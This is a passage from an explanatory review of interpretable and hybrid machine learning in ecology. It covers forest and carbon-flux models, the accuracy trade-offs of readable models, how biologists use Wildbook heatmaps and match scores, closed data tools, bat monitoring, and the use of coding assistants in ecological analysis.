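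A 600-year simulation showed a clearer difference. The hybrid settled into a forest much like the real one, while the equations alone gave an implausible result for "short-lived breeders", small trees with high death rates. This may be because the equations compensate for each other's errors. In the hybrid, larger trees of this type were more likely to die, as ecologists expect, but with the fixed growth formula they were estimated to be less likely to die. A readable parameter can therefore be wrong because of an error in a different equation.

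#### Reading the learned curve

The network inside FINN is still a black box, so Pichler and Käber used ALE plots to see what it had learned about growth. With the fixed formula, growth levelled off as light increased, but with the network it kept rising almost in a straight line for all five types. The network also predicted that short-lived breeders and "fast growers" would grow with almost no light.

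For short-lived breeders, this agrees with field evidence that they persist under a closed canopy. For fast growers, Pichler and Käber consider it an artefact, because these trees die quickly in deep shade and the model almost never had to predict their growth there. FINN therefore still needs explaining afterwards, but only for one process with a few inputs, and ecologists can check the explanation against what they know about growth.

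Pichler and Käber did not test forecasts under new conditions, and they warn that the data may not always be enough to identify the right curve. For example, a species may be missing from a patch either because it grew slowly or because it died often. The Panama plot has little environmental variation, so testing FINN there could not show whether it learns how trees respond to climate. In *Hybrid Forest Models*, Käber and Pichler (2026) say they next want to test FINN over larger areas with more varied environments.

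### Other ways to combine equations and networks

In FINN, a network replaces one equation. Wesselkamp, Moser and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Informed Neural Networks*, tested five designs that keep all the equations. They predicted a forest's daily carbon uptake through photosynthesis using PRELES, an existing model that calculates it from light, temperature, rainfall and the dryness of the air.

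| Design | How PRELES enters |
|---|---|
| Bias correction | The network receives the predictions of PRELES and corrects them |
| Parallel | The network predicts the error of PRELES, and the two outputs are added |
| Regularisation | Training penalises the network for departing from PRELES |
| Domain adaptation | The network trains on data simulated by PRELES, then on real measurements |
| Embedding | One network sets the parameters of PRELES, and a second corrects its output |

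For regularisation, training minimises

$$L = \text{MSE}(y, \hat{y}_{NN}) + \lambda\,\text{MSE}(\hat{y}_{PHY}, \hat{y}_{NN})$$

where MSE is the average squared difference, *y* is the measured carbon uptake, and the two ŷ terms are the predictions of the network and of PRELES. A larger λ ties the network more closely to PRELES.

The team used measurements from five European forests and always tested the models on 2008 at Hyytiälä in Finland. When the training data came from other years at Hyytiälä, only the parallel design beat a plain neural network. When the data came from the other four forests, bias correction and embedding had the lowest errors. Embedding was also best when both the forest and the year were new, and it lost little accuracy when the team kept only one day of data per week.

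These results suggest that ecological equations help most when a model has to work somewhere new. But the evidence is limited because there was only one test site and the error ranges overlapped in the hardest test. Hyytiälä is also where researchers developed PRELES, so the model's equations may suit that forest unusually well. The pattern fits broader research on carbon uptake. *Role-Aware Conditional Inference for Spatiotemporal Ecosystem Carbon Flux Prediction* (2026) reports that neural networks often beat process models where measurements are dense but get worse where measurements are sparse or conditions change, and that hybrid models partly solve this problem.

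Good equations can also make the network unnecessary. Wesselkamp and colleagues simulated predators and their prey and gave each model only nine observations. The parallel design beat a plain network, but the equations alone did better than both, even with a simplified feeding equation.

All five designs use an ordinary network to supply either the final prediction or a correction to it, so they are harder to interpret than FINN. Wesselkamp and colleagues had to vary one input at a time to see how the networks responded. They concluded from the parallel design that PRELES might be too sensitive to rain, but said further tests were needed to confirm this.

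### What does interpretability cost in accuracy?

The cost depends on the data, and on tables of named variables it is often small. These are the direct comparisons from the studies of plants by Arens and colleagues, trunks by Lößl and colleagues, streams by Welchowski and colleagues, and the Panama plot:

| Task and measure | Readable model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Plant ranges, AUC | 0.840 (logistic regression) | 0.859 (random forest) |
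| Plant ranges, measure that favours rare presences | 79.3 (logistic regression) | 86.9 (random forest) |
| Trunk diameter, variation explained | 0.79 (linear regression) | 0.83 (neural network) |
| Stream condition, share correct | 55% (logistic regression) | 57% (boosted trees) |
| Tree numbers and basal area in Panama, rank correlation | above 0.9 (forest equations) | 0.5–0.8 (neural network) |

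The black box does better in four of the five rows, though only slightly except for rare presences. The Panama row shows that a black box can do much worse when there are only seven censuses to learn from and ecologists already have reasonable equations. The black box's advantage was much larger for tree species richness in the United States, but the randomly chosen test cells favoured the flexible models.

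The trunk data support Rudin's experience in New York. Separating the trees by hand improved every model more than switching from a regression to a network did.

None of these comparisons includes a boosted additive model with pairs of variables, which is the interpretable model most likely to close the remaining gap. In the plant data, smooth curves did no better than logistic regression with squared terms, so the random forest's advantage probably comes from interactions, some of which pair terms could capture. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes such models as generally comparable in accuracy to random forests and boosted trees, while *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) places them between simple models and black boxes. An ecologist could find out how they compare for a particular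 species by fitting a model with pair terms and a black box, then testing both on distant blocks of land.

Results from outside ecology are just as mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which interpretable models lost only a little accuracy. But *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven standard tabular datasets and shows that the loss can be severe. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and the best black box 0.716. On another, probably a widely used set of forest cover types, the scores were 0.476 and 0.942. A single decision tree scored 0.844 on that dataset, but a tree is readable only if it is small.

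### Where no readable model competes

Photographs remain the clearest case where ecologists need a black box, because an additive model needs variables that are meaningful on their own, and single pixels are not. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades designing image features by hand but never matched the performance of networks that learn their own features. People easily recognise a puma but cannot write down, pixel by pixel, how they do it.

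For images, Rudin proposes prototype networks, which can be about as accurate as ordinary networks. They are better described as partly interpretable, because they compare pictures using internal signals that nobody can read. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen ask what people should do if post-hoc explanations fail and interpretable models cannot scale to large general-purpose systems. The question applies to ecology too, because many camera-trap programs now build on such systems.

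Ecologists can often limit how much depends on the black box. A network can turn a million photographs into a list of species, places and dates, and people can check a sample of that list against the pictures. The ecologist can then use an additive model of rainfall, land cover and distance to roads to study what determines where the animals live. The part of the analysis that leads to a conservation decision would then consist of curves that an ecologist can read. The network's errors still affect the result, especially if it misses one species more often in dense forest, so the checked sample has to cover each habitat.

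## What keeps field scientists from using explanations?

Researchers made nearly all the explanations described so far for other researchers. People who do fieldwork or act on a model's output may want explanations for different reasons, and may have good reasons to do without them. A few teams have asked them about this, and one team also spent five months studying a set of heatmaps that biologists had been able to open for at least three years.

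### Trusting an app and still checking it

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Humans, AI, and Context*, interviewed 20 people who use Merlin, a free phone app from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology that identifies birds from photographs or recordings. They chose people whose knowledge of birds and AI varied widely. All but one used the app at least once a week.

The participants thought Merlin was trustworthy, but they checked its suggestions and accepted only some of them. Kim and colleagues also asked about two imaginary cases in which a mistake would have consequences: a vet who has to know the species of a sick bird to choose a treatment, and a game show contestant who wins or loses money by identifying birds. Some participants who trusted the app in ordinary use would not have relied on it in such a case.

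Merlin's users already trusted it, so they didn't need explanations to build trust, which is a common reason for recommending them. They needed a way to check each answer, and birdwatchers can often do that by looking at the bird. An official using a map of suitable habitat for 2080 can't check it by observation, so an explanation is more important there. Most uses of Merlin are also low-stakes, and many of its users are hobbyists, so the interviews are only a rough guide to how professional ecologists behave.

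### Practitioners in the Global South

For *Explainable AI in Practice*, Okolo and Lin (2024) interviewed 12 people who build AI for social purposes in poorer countries. Eight listed agriculture or the environment among their fields. Their projects included detecting cassava disease in Uganda and predicting poaching in Southeast Asia and East Africa.

All 12 thought that explanations would help their work, but only three used them. Some of the others first said that they did and then could not name a method. The nine gave a variety of reasons:

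- Three said that they lacked the knowledge to apply the methods or to interpret the results.
- Two lacked the computing power.
- Two saw little need. One of these used a type of model whose objective can be read directly.
- Others mentioned the effort of adding the methods to a working system, the limits of the project, or methods that do not scale to large problems.

Of the three who did use explanations, one found it hard to choose a method and another struggled to get software packages to work together. The third said the practical benefit was mainly in presenting results in publications, and that anything difficult to set up would be a low priority. Publishing is probably a common motive, since ten of the 12 worked at least partly in universities, where publications matter a lot.

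The participants disagreed about whether explanations would benefit the people who receive the predictions. Two doubted it, because they had found it hard to explain a model's output to policymakers and bankers. Several thought that users mainly need to understand the data. This seems right for poaching. Records of snares come from the places that rangers patrol, so a ranger who knows that the training data include nothing from the northern half of the park can discount the model's predictions there. A ranking of variables would not reveal this gap. One participant used no software and instead explained in meetings, in plain words, how the model reached its predictions.

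### Wildbook and its heatmaps

The most detailed evidence comes from *Transparency in the Wild* (Turri, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a study of Wildbook. Wildbook is a family of websites where biologists identify individual animals from photographs, with separate sites for sharks, sea turtles, snow leopards and others. The non-profit Wild Me develops them.

Biologists estimate the number of animals they cannot see all at once by matching individuals between surveys. Suppose a team photographs 30 snow leopards one year and 30 the next, and 15 appear in both sets. The standard estimate multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 30 × 30 / 15 = 60 leopards. If the team fails to recognise five of the 15, the overlap falls to 10 and the estimate rises to 90. A few missed matches can therefore make a stable population appear to be growing.

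Identifying an animal on Wildbook goes like this:

1. The biologist uploads a photograph with its date and place. Software draws a box around the animal, and the biologist corrects the box if necessary.
2. One or more matching algorithms compare the animal with those in the database.
3. The site lists the most similar animals, each with a "match score".
4. For each candidate, the biologist can open a heatmap that highlights the regions of the two photographs that counted most.
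5. The biologist decides whether the two animals are the same.

The Hotspotter algorithm compares small patches of animals' markings, and Turri and colleagues class it as interpretable because it can show which patches matched. MiewID is a neural network that turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares the lists. Wild Me plans to rely mainly on MiewID, so explaining matches has become more pressing.

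Turri and colleagues attended nine meetings with Wild Me's machine learning team and six with its product team, trained a copy of MiewID on photographs of beluga whales, and read four sets of training material that users had written for their colleagues. They also sorted 362 posts from the users' online forum and interviewed five experienced users, who worked with sevengill sharks, sperm whales, giant sea bass, sea turtles and snow leopards.

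#### Who used the maps, and for what

The heatmaps were most useful to the people who build the software. Wild Me's engineers looked at them to find out why a model had made a mistake, showed them to each other in meetings, and used them to answer a forum user who had reported errors.

Biologists used the maps much less. All five interviewees matched animals by eye and used the software to shorten the list of candidates. The sea turtle specialist usually zoomed in on the photographs instead of opening a map. The snow leopard researcher used the maps as a starting point for finding shared markings. The shark specialist had used the site for nine years and did not know the maps existed.

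Some interviewees relied on drawings designed for the species they study, such as a trace of the rear edge of a whale's tail or marks over the spots on a sea bass. Whale researchers already compare tails by their edges, so they can check the trace against the photograph in seconds. With a heatmap, they have to work out which feature in the highlighted area mattered.

Two interviewees also showed the heatmaps to policymakers, government officials and other researchers to justify using the software and to support the validity of their results. The turtle specialist also used them to teach newcomers how the models work. The product team likewise regarded the maps as a way to build trust.

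This use is worrying because an official cannot tell a good heatmap from a bad one, and the snow leopard researcher reported that the maps sometimes highlight patterns that do not match. The team warns of this in its training material. The share of correct matches among animals whose identity is known from other evidence would be a better argument to give the official.

#### What confused people

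Many users had trouble finding the maps. The button that opens them is called "inspect", which does not suggest an explanation. Wild Me also deletes the maps one to two weeks after a match to save storage, and the button then disappears. Forum users complained about this repeatedly. A biologist who returns from a season in the field cannot use the maps to review a doubtful match from last month.

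The change to neural networks made the maps worse. Hotspotter's maps show matching features in both photographs, but the engineers found that maps for the neural networks sometimes have odd grid-like patterns that nobody can interpret. Turri and colleagues tried a different heatmap method on their own copy of MiewID and struggled to get sensible results. One likely reason is that the usual methods explain a score for a class, such as "puma", and MiewID has no classes. A heatmap can instead explain the similarity between two photographs, but then every candidate match needs its own heatmap. Wild Me chose Grad-CAM++ partly for its speed, because users already wait a long time for matches.

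The match scores confused people even more, and experienced users had invented their own rules. The turtle specialist treated a score above 1 as a probable match and expected little from anything lower. Training material for sea bass gave 2 as the threshold for a possible match and 200 for a near-certain one. Both rules may work, because each algorithm calculates scores differently, and the range also changes when engineers retrain a model.

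Newer users read the scores as percentages. One user with two results scoring around 5 asked whether this meant 50% confidence if the maximum was 10. Wild Me's staff replied that the scores are not probabilities and have little meaning in themselves. They considered removing the scores but kept them because experienced users found them helpful.

Wild Me could use the many matches experts have already confirmed to make the scores understandable without explaining any model. If 80 of every 100 pairs that scored between 4 and 6 turned out to show the same animal, the site could print "about 80%" beside a score of 5. Engineers would have to recalculate the scale for each algorithm and each new version. Turri and colleagues want to try presenting the scores differently, which they note would also take little computing.

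#### What people asked for

Few of the requests were for better explanations of a match. Users mostly wanted to know three things.

Users wanted to know which photographs the software can handle. Some learned only after uploading a large batch that the system rejected the type, size or quality of their images. One reported that Hotspotter seemed to match only pictures cropped to the same proportions. Users also disagreed about whether it matters which side of the animal they label a photograph as showing, which a sentence in the documentation would settle.

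Users of Wild Me's algorithms wanted to know how often each one is right. Wild Me does not generally publish this, so they worked it out themselves. A group of snow leopard researchers tested two algorithms and published the results. A sea bass researcher judged by trial and error that one algorithm had about a 97% chance of including the right fish among its top 20 candidates.

Senior biologists often check the matches made by volunteers and students, usually outside the website, so users also asked for accounts that can suggest a match but not confirm it. Matches would remain "unapproved" until an experienced colleague had looked at them. This would protect the database from the kind of error that inflated the leopard estimate, and it requires no explanation method.

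Of the forum posts that Turri and colleagues sorted, 41% concerned confusion about how to use the site, 33% requested features, 15% reported errors, and fewer than 5% concerned transparency. These posts probably understate the need for transparency, because people who do not know that the heatmaps exist cannot complain about them, and many of the questions about scores and photographs are really about how the models behave.

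The study is limited because its five interviewees all lived in the United States and the team recruited partly from the forum's most active users. But such users should know the site better than most, and even they had largely ignored the maps.

### The barriers ecologists name

*Human-centric skills are essential for the responsible and rigorous application of AI*, by Kendall-Bar, Payne and colleagues, lists the practical problems that keep ecologists from using AI at all. The list comes from a week-long workshop of 35 experts in ecology and AI who have mostly overcome these problems, so it is an informed opinion about why other ecologists don't use AI, not a survey of them.

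An ecologist facing dozens of models may not know whether any of them suits the question or accepts the available kind of data. Learning to use a neural network can also take months, which is most worthwhile if the ecologist will reuse the method in several projects. For a single short study, Kendall-Bar and colleagues think a familiar method is often the better choice.

Ecologists also have to prepare the data, adjust the model's settings and find a computer powerful enough to run it. Kendall-Bar and colleagues point out that computing power is less of a problem than many ecologists assume, since small models and adapted versions of large ones often run on ordinary computers. Programming language is another obstacle, because most teaching material uses Python, while many ecologists know R. The R packages described earlier largely remove this obstacle for models of climate variables, but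 heatmap software for image networks is mostly in Python.

A third group of problems concerns transparency. Ecologists rarely have formal training in AI, and the tools for interpreting models change quickly and follow no common standard. Ecologists therefore find explanation methods hard to choose and evaluate.

Weak incentives make these problems worse. Universities and funders reward new models more than tutorials, so people who could write a good SHAP guide for ecologists gain little from it. Colleagues pass on much of the practical knowledge, such as when a model tends to fail, through informal help that also does little for their careers. Researchers also have reasons not to share data, since a clean, documented dataset takes weeks to prepare and publishing the exact locations of a rare species can help poachers.

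Reviews of AI in ecology rarely cover interpretability, according to *The first systematic map of evidence syntheses* (Poo Hernandez, Santos and colleagues, 2026), which examined 72 systematic reviews and similar syntheses published from 2017 to 2025. Only three compared AI methods with conventional ecological or statistical models. Only nine covered what affects a model's performance, and those mostly discussed the size of the dataset, unbalanced classes and tuning. An ecologist who turns to a review to choose between a regression and a random forest will therefore usually find a list of applications rather than a comparison. These counts describe reviews, so they do not show what share of individual studies explain their models.

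### Which barriers could an explanation remove?

Most of the barriers in these studies would remain even if every explanation were perfect.

| Barrier | Example | Would a good explanation help? |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing why the model gave this answer | A snow leopard researcher checks which markings matched | Yes, if it is faithful |
| Not knowing whether the model uses a shortcut | Engineers look for the cause of an error | Yes, as a lead to test |
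| Not knowing how often the model is right | A sea bass researcher estimates this by trial and error | No, this takes a test on known cases |
| Misreading a score | A user takes a score of 5 to mean 50% | No, this takes a calibrated scale |
| Lack of skill or training | Practitioners cannot choose or interpret a method | No, explanation methods add to what they must learn |
| Lack of computing power or money | Practitioners have no graphics processors | No, explanations need extra computing |
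| Lack of time or reward | Publications count for more than users' understanding | No |
| Closed data, devices or software | A company withholds raw data | No |

Researchers designed explanation methods for the problems in the first two rows, which matter most to people who develop or test a model. A biologist who only uses a model is more likely to meet the problems further down. This may explain why Wildbook's engineers liked the heatmaps more than its users did.

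An interpretable model, such as an additive model, takes skill to fit, but explaining it takes no further skill or computing. For practitioners with little of either, this matters more than the small differences in accuracy. Okolo and Lin recommend interpretable models for the same reason. One of their participants already used a regression limited to 20 variables because it worked well enough.

### Black boxes outside the model

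A paper by the ecologist Ivan Jarić and colleagues, which appeared in the journal *BioScience* in August 2026 according to ThePrint, an Indian news site, widens the problem. The authors apply "black box" to any tool whose workings researchers cannot inspect, including tools that supply data to a model. The University of Exeter's *Scientists increasingly depend on ‘black-box’ tools they cannot control or fully understand* summarises their examples:

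- Companies process satellite images with methods that they keep secret.
- Some tracking devices give researchers an animal's calculated positions but not the raw signals.
- Search engines and social media, which ecologists use to study people's interest in wildlife, change their algorithms without notice.
- Survey companies disclose little about how they recruit respondents, or whether AI agents filled in some of the answers.

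Explaining a model cannot reveal problems introduced before the data reach it. Suppose a collar records a deer's position every ten minutes, and the manufacturer's software deletes points that look like errors before the ecologist sees the data. If it deletes quick dashes across a road and back, a model of the deer's movements will predict that deer avoid the road. A SHAP value for distance to the road would be large and faithful to the model, but the conclusion about deer would be wrong. The ecologist could discover this only from the raw positions, or by carrying the collar across a road and checking what the software returns.

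Jarić and colleagues recommend testing closed tools by comparing them with data that researchers can inspect. They also suggest using open-source tools where possible, comparing several methods, and recording the version and settings of every tool. Co-author Karen Anderson of the University of Exeter adds that secrecy is only part of the problem, since some tools have become so complex that even their developers may struggle to understand them.

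Money can also be an obstacle. In *Thinking Outside the Black Box*, a set of guidelines for ecologists, Ferrari, Conklin and colleagues (2026) point out that Google now sets monthly computing limits for non-commercial projects on Earth Engine, its service for analysing satellite images. If one group runs an analysis within its allowance, another group may be unable to repeat it, even with the published code.

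Publishing a model's code helps only if people use it. Wild Me has published MiewID's code, and Turri and colleagues used it to train their own copy, but the biologists on the forum still did not know what a score of 0.2 meant.

### Counting bats with a network nobody explains

The British Bat Survey uses a neural network to monitor bats without any explanation method. Ammar, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and decision support in applied ecology*, present it as a model of responsible AI use. Volunteers across the UK put out recorders, and the network, BatDetect2, finds bat calls in the spectrograms and identifies the species. Ecologists then review uncertain calls and those of rare or difficult species, and their corrections are used in further training. The results are used to estimate national population trends, which the government uses to report on the state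 of wildlife.

Several safeguards take the place of an explanation. The developers of BatDetect2 published it and tested it against benchmarks, so outsiders can examine its error rates. The survey sets a low detection threshold so that the network misses few bats, and people remove the extra false alarms this causes. Annual reports describe the methods and any changes to them. The organisers use the detections to estimate trends, not to prosecute anyone, and they get consent from volunteers and landowners and filter out the frequencies of human speech.

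A classifier's errors matter less when it is used to estimate a trend, because errors that stay the same from year to year largely cancel out. If the network finds 800 of every 1,000 calls each year, the index will rise and fall with the number of bats. But if a new version finds 900, the index will jump by 12.5% even if the number of bats stays the same. For this survey, a record of which version processed which recordings is more useful than a heatmap over a spectrogram. The Swedish forest inventory keeps its methods constant for the same reason.

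If experts review only the calls that the network classifies with low confidence, they will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence, so they would also need to check a random sample of the confident classifications. The survey saves storage by keeping only some of its audio, so nobody can later re-examine the discarded recordings with a better network. Ammar and colleagues do not report how many errors the experts find. One author works for the Bat Conservation Trust, which processes the survey's data, so the paper is partly an account of that organisation's own work.

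For higher-stakes decisions, Ammar and colleagues also recommend that developers document a model's design, training data and versions well enough for an outside audit, and that experts be able to examine the basis of its predictions. They want officials to agree in advance how accurate a model must be, with separate limits for missed cases and false alarms. In enforcement, for example, a false alarm about a gunshot sends rangers on a wasted trip, while a missed gunshot may mean the loss of an elephant. Explaining the model's predictions would not settle how many wasted trips are acceptable to save one elephant.

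### Do coding assistants lower the skill barrier?

An ecologist who cannot program can now ask a generative AI tool to fit a random forest and calculate its SHAP values. This removes much of the difficulty that the practitioners interviewed by Okolo and Lin described in 2023.

*Ten simple rules for effective use of generative AI for code development* (King, Abowd and colleagues, 2026) describes a project to build an index of how well communities and landscapes in an area can withstand wildfire. A team of six combined satellite images, vegetation data and census figures with code in both R and Python. They used AI tools to make the code consistent, write the documentation, and catch faults such as fixed values left in by mistake. The team estimates that the same work would have taken months by hand.

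The team still had to judge the results, and a scientist with more than ten years of experience made every major decision. The team drew maps and distributions at each stage to catch errors, and used one AI model to review code that another had written. In long sessions, an assistant sometimes lost track of earlier decisions and proposed complicated fixes for problems it had already solved, so the team learned to start again with a short summary. King and colleagues warn that small choices in a species distribution model can change its conclusions, and that a user who does not understand the method may not notice.

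An AI assistant can produce a ranking of climate variables in minutes, but a beginner may not know that the ranking needs checking. An assistant also speeds up the checks, so the main obstacle is now deciding to do them. Testing a method on an invented species, for example, used to take days of programming, which is probably one reason so few ecologists do it.

An AI assistant adds a new black box if it runs an analysis itself and returns only a conclusion. Neither the ecologist nor a reviewer can then trace the steps, and a second request may give a different answer. If the assistant instead writes a script and the ecologist saves it, anyone can read the analysis and rerun it on the same data, even though the network that wrote the script is opaque.

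Ferrari and colleagues are more worried than King and colleagues. They argue that tools that are easy to use but hard to understand invite misuse, and they advise ecologists to prefer simpler, interpretable methods when these are enough. In support, they cite a study in which ChatGPT-3.5 sorted papers for a literature review about as well as an older, non-generative algorithm. That model is several generations old, so the study is weak evidence about current tools, but the advice does not depend on it.

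Their concern about speed is more convincing. In the past, the effort of assembling and analysing data discouraged people from testing ideas they had not thought through. An AI agent can test 100 possible interactions between species in an afternoon, and at the usual 5% threshold about five will look real by chance. Explanations can be abused in the same way, because an ecologist could produce a dozen rankings with different methods and settings and report the one that fits the hypothesis. Writing down the method before seeing the results would prevent this. Ferrari and colleagues also recommend planning the analysis before deciding whether to use AI.

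Coding assistants may also leave some people further behind. According to UC Santa Barbara, King cited a UN report that about two-thirds of people in some high-income countries use generative AI, compared with about 5% in many low-income ones. The practitioners who most lacked skills and computing power are therefore among the least likely to have these assistants.

Mammola (2026) argues in *Will AI inadvertently push a natural history renaissance?* that as AI takes over programming and statistics, expert observation in the field becomes the scarce resource. This seems largely true of explanations. Software showed that a network relied on bends in the stems of ash trees, but only someone who knows trees could judge that a bend is a poor way to recognise an ash.

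### Do explanations improve field decisions?

None of these studies measured whether people made better decisions with an explanation than without one. Turri and colleagues observed how people used heatmaps, Kim and colleagues asked people about their trust in an app, and Okolo and Lin asked practitioners what they thought of explanations. People can like an explanation that makes them worse at the task, for instance by leading them to accept a wrong match.

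Wildbook would be a good place for a trial because the correct answers are available for some photographs. The sperm whale researcher in the study is building a catalogue that links photographs of whales to their genetic identities. Researchers could show biologists pairs of tail photographs from such a catalogue, with a heatmap for a random half, and count the wrong and missed matches. Some pairs would have to show different whales that the software ranks highly as matches, because a heatmap could either expose that mistake or make it more convincing.

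The trial would need about 1,500 pairs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in biologists' error rate from 5% of pairs without a heatmap to 3% with one. Thirty biologists judging 100 pairs each would cover both conditions, but in practice the trial would need somewhat more judgments because each person tends to repeat the same kinds of mistake. A third condition, in which biologists see how often the algorithm is right but no heatmap, would test whether the information users asked for helps them more than the explanation they were given.
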